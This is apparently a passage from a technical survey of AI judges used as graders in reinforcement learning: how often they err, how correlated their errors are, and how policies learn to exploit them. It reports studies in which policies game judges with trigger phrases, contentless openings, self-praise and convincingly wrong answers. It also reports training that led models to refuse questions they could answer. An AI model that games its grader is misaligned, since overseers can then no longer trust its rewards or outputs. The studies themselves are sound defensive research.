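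More recent tests give judge models the appearance of an answer without the content. Gupta and Joshi cite one that used single symbols and generic openings, such as "Thought Process:", with no solution. The average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

### Grading answers the judge could not have written

Without a reference answer, a judge must either work out the right answer or find a flaw in the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer questions and judge one another's answers. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning, and all had known answers that the judges did not see.

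The judges rejected many correct answers to hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report a false-negative rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a mistake in their own solution led them to reject a correct answer. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the judge's written reasoning contained such a mistake.

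The opposite error, accepting wrong answers, was more common when the answering model was strong. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the models only on problems that each had got wrong at least once, so a difference in problems is unlikely to explain the drop. Weak models contradict themselves or make slips that are easy to spot, whereas a strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then argue consistently from that mistake. At a rejection rate of 0.17, $J$ cannot exceed 0.17 even if the judge accepts every right answer.

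A better judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 0.65, which corresponds to a $J$ of only 0.30.

Newer judges are much better on fixed tests. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labeled for objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured 66.7% for GPT-4o and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even with Gemini's built-in reasoning switched off. But a judge's ranking can depend heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and close to last on JudgeBench. JudgeBench also gives the judge two answers, and the difference between them can help it find an error, which isn't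 possible when it grades a single answer. The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 came from changing the source of the answers, so a judge that scores well on older models' answers may not do as well on those of a stronger policy.

### Answers about images

Multimodal judges can make all of these errors and also misread the picture. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) cites accuracies of 70% to 76% for frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two responses and guessing gives 50%. One cause is that models pay less attention to an image as their output gets longer. The judge gives its score at the end, when it may be relying on how fluent or long the responses are.

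Kumar and colleagues tried a prompt that tells the judge to describe the images first, then list the claims in each response, check them against its descriptions, and score the two responses from 1 to 10. Without any training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on multimodal reasoning. The second gain is small for a test of 500 examples.

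The two causes of error, poor vision and reliance on text, need different remedies. To separate them, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed a visual detail in correct responses, such as an object's color or the number of objects, but left the reasoning plausible. They tested whether the judge preferred the original response. They also asked it about the picture directly, to test whether it could perceive the image correctly.

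Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the original response over the altered one in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of all cases it also got the direct question wrong, so it had misread the picture. In 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still followed the false description. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, had a lower total of 23.5%, and more than half of its errors were also of the second kind. Reading the picture more accurately would therefore have fixed less than half of the errors. Both judges did better when the altered response also contained bad reasoning, which gave them a flaw to find in the text. Both models are small, and larger ones may make the two kinds of error in different proportions.

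Some pipelines do not show the judge the image. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about images and used a text-only judge to compare its answers with reference answers, in order to keep visual biases and the weaknesses of vision models out of the grade. The judge returns 1 or 0 rather than a continuous score, to limit misjudgments. This approach needs a reference answer for every question, and it cannot detect when the trained model describes the image wrongly but still gives the correct final answer.

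### Why nine judges are worth about two

A developer could compensate for unreliable single judges by taking the majority verdict of several, which works well if their errors are independent. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The panel reached 72.0% accuracy, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

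The reason is that the judges got the same items wrong. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With $k=9$ and $\bar\phi=0.391$, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent errors would have made them wrong on about 0.02%.

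Using judges from different companies barely helped, because models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating the judges' error rates from their disagreements, closed at most 11% of the gap to what judges with independent errors would achieve.

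Some of the answers counted as errors on this task are disagreements with people about ambiguous sentences. But the result was similar on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses with a fixed correct label. There the panel had 1.99 effective votes and an accuracy of 92.7%, while its best member reached 95.5%. A developer without labeled examples can't tell which member is best, but a panel still protects them against picking a bad judge.

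### Wrong verdicts and badly written rubrics

A rubric replaces one vague question about quality with several narrower ones, but judges get many of those wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical criteria, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific criteria. The test compared the judge with a panel of frontier models, so errors that the whole panel shared would not show up in these rates. In another test, 18 judges had balanced accuracies ranging from 56% to 85% on the harder half of the disputed criteria.

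A judge that made no such errors would still be limited to the criteria in its prompt. Suppose a medical rubric gives points for naming the likely diagnosis, listing the warning signs and advising a visit to a doctor. An answer that does all three and also recommends a dangerous dose gets full marks, even though the verdict on every criterion is correct. If $S$ is the score that the judge gives, $S^*$ the score that a perfect judge would give with the same rubric, and $Q$ the quality that the developer wants to reward, the total error is

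$$S - Q = (S - S^*) + (S^* - Q)$$

A better judge reduces the first term. Only a better rubric reduces the second.

The two terms require different tests. A developer can find wrong verdicts by having people or a stronger judge regrade the answers, one criterion at a time. Finding faults in the rubric requires comparing whole answers without it. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a strong judge did not become more likely to credit criteria wrongly, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

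## What training does with a judge's errors

A judge's measured error rates hold only for answers like those used to measure them. During training, the policy's answers shift toward whatever earns more reward. If the judge wrongly favors answers with a certain form, such as a particular opening phrase or layout, the policy can learn to produce that form and make a rare error common.

Suppose a judge accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, and otherwise accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. At the start of training, 1% of answers contain the phrase. The false-positive rate is then about 6% and $J$ is about 0.84, so the judge looks good. But an answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while without it a right answer averages 0.9 and a wrong one 0.05. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the judge accepts everything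 and $J$ is zero. The "rate, not fate" result of Rad and colleagues assumes a fixed $J$, so it does not cover this case.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) planted errors of this kind in the reward for simple arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report the following results. With clean rewards, the policy solved 85.6% of the problems at the first attempt. When the checker also accepted any answer containing a particular word, the share fell to 0.6%. A second trigger, a polite opening word, limited the share to 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a third trigger, which worked only half the time.

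The loss depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much the trigger raised an answer's expected reward. This explains the third case, since a policy that already solves most problems gains nothing from a trigger that earns reward half the time. It also explains why Egashira and colleagues found that the overall error rate and $J$ predicted the outcome poorly, since neither measures whether the errors share a feature that the policy can reproduce. The tasks were easy and the errors were hand-written, whereas real graders may have several interacting flaws that depend on the question.

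A policy can also learn to avoid a form of answer that the checker rejects. When the checker rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese. The switch was strange, but the policy still had to solve the problem to earn its reward.

Judges with unintended flaws have produced the same collapses. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge accepted a stock opening with no solution after it, and 94% of the policy's outputs became that opening. In another, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

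One remedy is to harden the judge. Researchers searched for short strings that flipped its verdict, then fine-tuned it to reject them. This cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. The fine-tuning closed the loopholes that the policy would have reached in those runs but left others open, since a fresh search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The researchers tested the method on only one pairing of policy and judge.

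Changing the type of judge may help more. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on second-stage verifiers, the policy exploited a fine-tuned judge that writes out its reasoning, and the reward diverged from true accuracy near step 450. A discriminative verifier, trained to classify answers, remained robust.

Occasional access to a trusted grader gave only limited help. In the arithmetic experiments, when it was used on every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

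### Which loophole the policy finds first

A judge may have many such flaws, and testing the judge alone doesn't show which of them matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that a policy first exploits the pattern that collects rewards fastest. If each training step samples $N$ answers, a share $p$ of them follow the pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern with probability $f$, then

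$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

is the expected number of rewarded answers of that type per step. The table compares two invented patterns, with $N = 256$ as in the experiments. Its last two rows give the average GRPO advantage of one answer that follows the pattern, $(f-q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers ($p$) | 1% | 4% |
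| Judge's acceptance rate ($f$) | 90% | 50% |
| Exposure | 2.3 per step | 5.1 per step |
| Average advantage on hard questions ($q$ = 20%) | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Average advantage on easy questions ($q$ = 65%) | 0.52 | −0.31 |

The policy is likely to exploit pattern B before pattern A because B collects rewards more than twice as fast, even though an audit of the judge alone would flag A. In the experiments, a pattern began to spread rapidly after collecting between 234 and 804 rewards. If that point comes at 400 rewards and the rates stay constant, B would reach it at about step 78 and A at about step 174.

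To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics against seven judges, all of which compared the answer with a reference. They chose 14 known types of answer without mathematical content and measured how often each judge accepted each type. They then mixed these answers in different amounts into a short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all of them. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate were right in 6 of those runs, and predictions based only on the policy's production rate were right in 2.

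Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. The judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of answers to hard questions and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. As the table shows, an accepted trick stands out more in a group where the other answers mostly fail. On easy questions, a pattern that the judge accepts half the time scores lower on average than an honest attempt, so training makes it rarer. Developers also most want to train on hard questions. The hard and easy questions came partly from different problem sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

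Exposure predicts the first loophole but not later ones. Once pattern B makes up most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches B's 50%, and B's advantage shrinks toward zero. Pattern A, which has a 90% acceptance rate, can then replace B if the policy still samples it. Lyu and colleagues saw this in several runs, in some cases only 10 or 20 steps after the first pattern had begun to spread rapidly.

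This makes patching loopholes one at a time unpromising. When the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, the policy still exploited a different pattern, as it had before the block. When they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, it exploited another, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. A more accurate judge was no safer. One judge, fine-tuned for verification, scored 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from, but the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-question runs and the original model in one of three. The policy did not exploit xVerify, a discriminative verifier, in any run.

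Without the extra fine-tuning, no run was exploited within 300 steps, and only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untouched policy matched any of the 14 patterns. In the main runs, the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, but six further runs with only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples, also matched the predictions from exposure. The experiments therefore support using exposure to predict the order in which loopholes open, but are weaker evidence of how often ordinary training reaches one. The check is still worth doing because it took only 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of what one run generates.

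### Wrong answers that look right

Contentless outputs are easy to notice once someone reads them. If the judge has no reference answer, the policy can also learn to write wrong answers that look right, which are harder to notice.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K and judge its own answers, then trained it to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The prompt suppressed reasoning, so accuracy was only about 20%, although the model could solve most of the problems when allowed to think. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy was still about 20%. This inflation did not occur when the same training loop rewarded correct answers instead, so it was caused by the judge's verdicts rather than the training algorithm.

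If the policy's accuracy is $a$ and the judge's error rates are $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$, the judge accepts a share $a(1-\rho^-) + (1-a)\rho^+$ of the answers. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is therefore

$$(1-a)\,\rho^+ - a\,\rho^- \;\le\; 1-a$$

When the policy was 20% accurate, the gap could reach 80 points and was measured at 73.5. When the policy could reason and was 84% accurate, the gap was 8.6 points out of a possible 16. As in the exposure experiments, the danger is greatest when the policy is mostly wrong.

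The trained policy's wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

The accepted wrong answers had become shorter, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. Requiring all three families to agree helped only briefly. When the unanimous verdict served as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge outside the panel accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. The policy had learned to make errors that all the judges miss, as expected when judges' errors are correlated.

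A better judge reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 pairings of judge and policy. The better the judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, the less the policy ended up fooling it (rank correlation −0.69). The gap in capability between judge and policy did not determine how soon hacking began. With only 12 pairings, the uncertainty intervals are wide, and the study could not formally separate the effect of the judge's own skill from that of the gap.

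A prompt telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain left the false-positive rate at 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, with the policy's answer still in view. The rate fell to 0.012, and the judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. The judge had already been able to solve the problems but had followed the policy's answer. Judges in the MT-Bench study similarly repeated a candidate's mistakes in their own solutions.

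A judge that solves each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. When such a judge provided the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the reward hacking, but the policy's math accuracy stayed flat.

The setting favored this remedy because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the prompt held the policy at 20% accuracy. Another result comes from a test on programming problems that selected the judge's favorite of 16 answers. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap between its pass rate and true quality from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou and colleagues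 found in *Variation in Verification* that judges that solve the problem first also reject many right answers on hard problems. Committing first in effect makes the judge write its own reference answer, which is only as good as the judge. It also needs a short final answer to compare, so it offers little for essays.

### How eleven rejections removed a category

False negatives can spread too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. A judge without reference answers accepted 70% to 80% of the answers at its default setting, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer everything. To teach abstention, the researchers made the judges stricter. In the main comparison,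 the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of them correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After 120 training steps, the model said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known before training, none of which had appeared in the training questions. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day states.

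The judge could recognize these capitals, but its threshold was too strict. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct for the Roman Republic, and at this setting it accepted only answers above 0.98. On such a question, "I don't know" gets a reward of 0.5 and the correct answer gets 0, so GRPO favors refusing. The policy also refused to answer most of the questions about former states' capitals where the judge would have accepted the correct answer.

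To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections, changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers, and trained again:

| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Known capitals refused, Llama | Known capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Even with none of the twelve rejected, Llama refused 31%, because the judge's other rejections made it cautious in general. With a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as grading against the reference answers did, changing the same twelve verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The models still knew the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model in the opening example gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused.

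A developer who tracked only accuracy and the overall abstention rate would have missed the loss. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, close to the 26.6 refused by models trained with equally strict random rejections, but the judges changed which answers the models refused. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because judges from different developers tend to doubt the same right answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the models lost 85% and 95% of the category.

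A judge's errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. When a lenient judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the policy memorized it for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to others. A preference about form did carry over. In all eight runs that tested this, policies trained with graders that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions. The policy learns the errors that depend on features it can recognize in a new question or in the form of its own answer.

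For this task, the policy's own votes were a better source of reward than a judge of similar size. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the reference; otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. This vote stays fixed, whereas majority-vote training recomputes the majority as the policy changes. On a scale of 0 to 100, the resulting models scored 0.2 points below those trained with real reference answers, averaged over six combinations of model and dataset. They refused to answer 9% to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals.

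The method depends on the untrained model's confidence roughly matching its accuracy. In one case, Qwen was overconfident on TriviaQA and scored 3.4 points lower than when it was trained with references. Raising the required agreement from 20 to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right cutoff takes a labeled sample. Compared with the vote, a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised scores by 2.0 points on average, and a judge that saw the reference raised them by 3.1.

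Reference answers can cause a related failure. On one dataset, string matching rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. These false rejections were spread evenly over all kinds of question and led to general refusal, with the model answering "I don't know" to everything by the end of four of six Qwen runs. False rejections concentrated in one category instead harmed performance in that category.

Yue and Vance recommend running the judge on the model's confident answers before training and counting rejections by question type, then counting the trained model's refusals by the same types. This requires the developer to think of the right categories. The evidence also comes from short factual answers, where refusing is an explicit option with its own reward. A test on a different refusal task was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

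### Rubric judges

Open-ended answers have no checkable truth, so it is hard to tell when a rising score stops reflecting quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding known biases to a rubric judge. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received the judge's normal score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain layout, a blessing, or praise of itself. They used the normal score alone as the measure of quality.

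Across four biases on each of two datasets, the policy exploited six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. The other two features were probably too rare in their datasets for the policy to find in time.

Policies exploited a bias sooner when the favored feature was already more common in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, the favored words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 478. The proposed explanation is that training toward good answers also reinforces any feature that accompanies them. The pattern rests on only six cases, but if it holds, the biases a policy exploits first are the hardest to distinguish from real improvement.

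The self-praise bias did the most harm. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by rubric, training with the normal score raised the model from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, some hacked models lost almost nothing, so a second judge can miss the damage caused by training with the first. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the training judge's preferences.

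The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes cases with no planted bias. With a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. It did not rise with a strong judge. In another study, policies hacked judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, at every size tested. Reasoning judges led to better scores from a stronger "gold" judge, but the policy had learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge too, with a win rate of 89.6% on creative writing. In the planted-bias study, an agent that reviewed training logs without access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs. Developers can use such flags to decide when to stop training, but the flags do not fix the reward.

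### Answers about images

The policy can also be rewarded for claims about a picture that the grader never checks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three automatic rewards. The first scored only the structure of the output and in practice favored refusals. The second also matched keywords from a reference answer. The third added points for mentioning visual evidence, again checked by keywords. A model with 235 billion parameters then classified each answer as reward hacking or not:

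| Reward | 2B model | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With visual-evidence keywords as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but size did not make up for a bad reward. Under the first reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. On requests where it is unclear whether the model should refuse, the smallest model's rate rose to 48.1%.

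The third reward did worse than the second at every size, even though it was meant to encourage attention to the picture. A policy can earn points for evidence by naming likely objects without looking for them. In a separate task about answering questions on charts, the researchers had a vision-language judge check the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

Yao and colleagues take this as proof that visual rewards help only when the check is reliable. The keyword result supports part of this claim well. The chart result is weaker evidence because the task changed along with the check and the drop is small. The same large model also supplied the training reward and the final evaluation, so the evaluation would be less likely to reveal a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors.

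### What a strong judge leaves out

Training against a judge can damage a model even when the judge's preferences are mostly sound. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Gnani.AI's 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. In an experimental branch, the team trained a 26-billion-parameter judge. It scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better answer, while a 235-billion-parameter judge scored 87.3. For each group of 16 answers, the smaller judge compared neighbors around a ring, so every answer appeared once first and once second, and position bias canceled out.

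Reinforcement learning against this judge raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It also caused three kinds of damage.

The first was wordiness. On tasks that ask for a short span copied from a text, the policy began putting the answer in a sentence, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens. Its answers contained the correct span about as often as before, but word-overlap scores fell by 24 to 38 points. The extra words may not bother a person reading the answer, but software that expects only the span will fail.

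The second failure was answering in the wrong language. When asked to translate into English, the policy used the right script 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the source text instead, so the answer itself was lost. Checkable rewards can also cause this kind of failure. The company's released version was trained only with checkable rewards, and the share of Indian-language extraction questions it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because nothing in the reward depended on using the right language.

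The third was the loss of reasoning, which was not part of the judge's input. The team gave a bonus to the shortest reasoning in each group, and the average length of reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score kept improving. Penalizing reasoning that was shorter or longer than a target length still cut it by 60% and lowered scores on competition mathematics by more than 25 points. The team settled on penalizing reasoning only when it exceeded a generous limit.

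The team added checkable rewards back in, intending 30% of the prompts to be mathematics and multiple-choice questions graded by rule, but their share in training fell to roughly 20%. The training software discards any group whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$, which is 44% at $p = 0.95$ and almost zero at $p = 0.5$. The software discarded 35% to 49% of the rule-graded groups and none of the judged ones, since the judge always ranks one answer above another. Questions of medium difficulty would have avoided most of the loss.

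Distillation repaired the damage better. The policy generated answers, the checkpoint from before the judge training supplied probabilities for each next token, and training moved the policy's probabilities toward the checkpoint's. This recovered 81% of the losses on the six damaged benchmarks, although the prompts contained no extraction or translation tasks. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics. It lost 4.8 points on school mathematics in Indian languages, because distillation also changes behavior that needed no repair.

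## Reusing the answer checker to grade descriptions and intermediate steps

A policy can learn a judge's errors during training, so developers have reason to keep the answer checker wherever they can. But the checker evaluates only the final answer. A model that answers questions about images can misread the picture, or ignore it, and still earn the full reward if its answer matches the reference. One group of methods addresses this by checking a second answer. The policy describes the image in text, a model answers the question from that text alone, and the checker compares this answer with the same reference.

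### Right answers reached without looking

*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision models on geometry problems, rewarding only the final answer and its format. It then examined a sample of the remaining errors and found that misread images caused 68% to 78% of them. In one example, a model referred to a right triangle that wasn't in the diagram but still guessed the correct answer. A checker that looks only at the answer and its format would reward that response despite the misreading. *Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to sort a model's errors by cause before and after ordinary GRPO training. Perception errors fell by only 7.6%, while reasoning errors fell by much more.

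A more direct test is to hide the images during training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the geometry set Geometry3K with every image replaced by a plain gray canvas. Its accuracy on tests with the real images rose by 12.5 points, compared with 23.8 points for a model trained with the real images, so about half of the gain did not depend on seeing diagrams in training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78% (95% interval: 64% to 92%). Learning the answer format does not explain this, because the 3-billion-parameter model's share was about the same on questions where the untrained model already gave an answer the checker could extract.

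The trained models still needed images at test time. Without them, none of the small models improved by more than 5 points. Training seems to have made the models better at using what they could already read from a picture.

To find out which visual skills had changed, Ye and colleagues built pairs of images that share a question but have different answers, and counted a pair as solved only if the model got both right. Scores for reading a value at a marked place improved by about 14 points with either real or gray training images. Scores for finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates changed by 1.8 points with real images, which is statistically equivalent to no change, and fell by 2.8 points with gray ones. In a longer run of 400 steps that also updated the vision encoder, the small model's geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score at locating named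 points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The 7-billion-parameter model did a little better at this skill, gaining 3.5 points after ordinary training with real images.

### Having a judge check the description

Perception-R1 adds a reward for describing the image correctly. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Pro solves each problem, and a text model extracts from its correct solutions a list of facts about the picture, such as the length of a line. A manual check found 96% of these facts accurate. During training, a judge model reads each of the policy's responses and decides, fact by fact, whether the response reflects it. If the list has $m$ facts and $o_j$ is 1 when the judge finds fact $j$ and 0 otherwise, the perception reward is

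$$r_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j$$

The training software adds a weighted perception reward, $r_v$, to the usual answer and format rewards. It also subtracts a repetition penalty, because the perception reward had made the policy repeat itself.

With 1,442 training problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.0% over eight benchmarks. With the repetition penalty but no perception reward, it averaged 51.7%, so the judge added about 1.4 points. Results got steadily worse as Xiao and colleagues replaced the judge with smaller models. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the perception reward rose quickly and leveled off early, a sign of reward hacking, and the policy ended below the untrained model on two mathematics benchmarks. Letting a 32-billion-parameter vision model score responses directly, without the list of facts, also did worse than the full method, which the team again attributes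 to hacking.

Developers have since used much larger judges for this purpose. In *DRT* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter model gives partial credit for intermediate reasoning and marks down answers that rest on hallucinated steps.

### Answering twice with one checker

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, replaced the judge with a second attempt at the question. Training on a question goes like this:

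1. The policy sees the image and the question. It writes a description meant to contain everything needed to answer, then its reasoning, then an answer $a$.
2. The checker compares $a$ with the reference answer $a^*$.
3. The same policy gets the question and its own description, without the image, and produces a second answer $\hat a$.
4. The checker compares $\hat a$ with $a^*$. If they match, the description earns the visual reward.

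The two rewards are

$$r_{\text{ans}} = \mathbb{1}[a = a^*] + \alpha f, \qquad r_{\text{vis}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat a = a^*] + \alpha f$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, $f$ is a score for following the required format, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The second pass takes extra computing time but needs no second model.

Take a bar chart of a company's sales by quarter, with values of 40, 55, 35 and 60, and the question of how much the best quarter exceeded the worst. The reference answer is 25. Suppose that the policy produces four rollouts, all in the right format:

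| Description | Answer with the image | Answer from the description | Separate advantages (answer, visual) | Advantage if the rewards are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four values correct | 25 | 25 | +1, +1 | +1.41 |
| "Sales peak in the fourth quarter" | 25 | 30 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| All four values correct | 35 | 25 | −1, +1 | 0 |
| Third bar misread as 45 | 20 | 20 | −1, −1 | −1.41 |

The second rollout has a useless description and a right answer, and the third has a good description and an arithmetic slip. If Vision-SR1 added the two rewards, both rollouts would get 1, which is the group's average, and the policy would learn nothing from either. It therefore computes a separate advantage for each reward, using that reward's own mean and standard deviation, and combines the two advantages only in the loss, each with a weight of 0.5. It also keeps separate penalties for drifting from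 the original policy.

This separation is most useful if training applies the visual advantage to the description's tokens, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it does. The loss function applies this advantage to the tokens of the second pass, which takes the description as input and produces new reasoning and a new answer. If the code follows that formula, it trains the policy to reason from descriptions and affects how the policy writes them only indirectly, through the shared parameters.

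Li and colleagues trained three models on about 47,000 questions covering mathematics, science and general images. They also trained each model on the same questions with the answer reward alone. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was as follows:

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | With the visual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
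| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Most of the improvement in the Qwen models came from the answer reward; the second pass added 1.7 and 1.5 points. It added 3.5 points for MiMo-VL, but nearly half of that came from one benchmark on estimating numbers and quantities, where the score rose from 33.5% to 44.6%.

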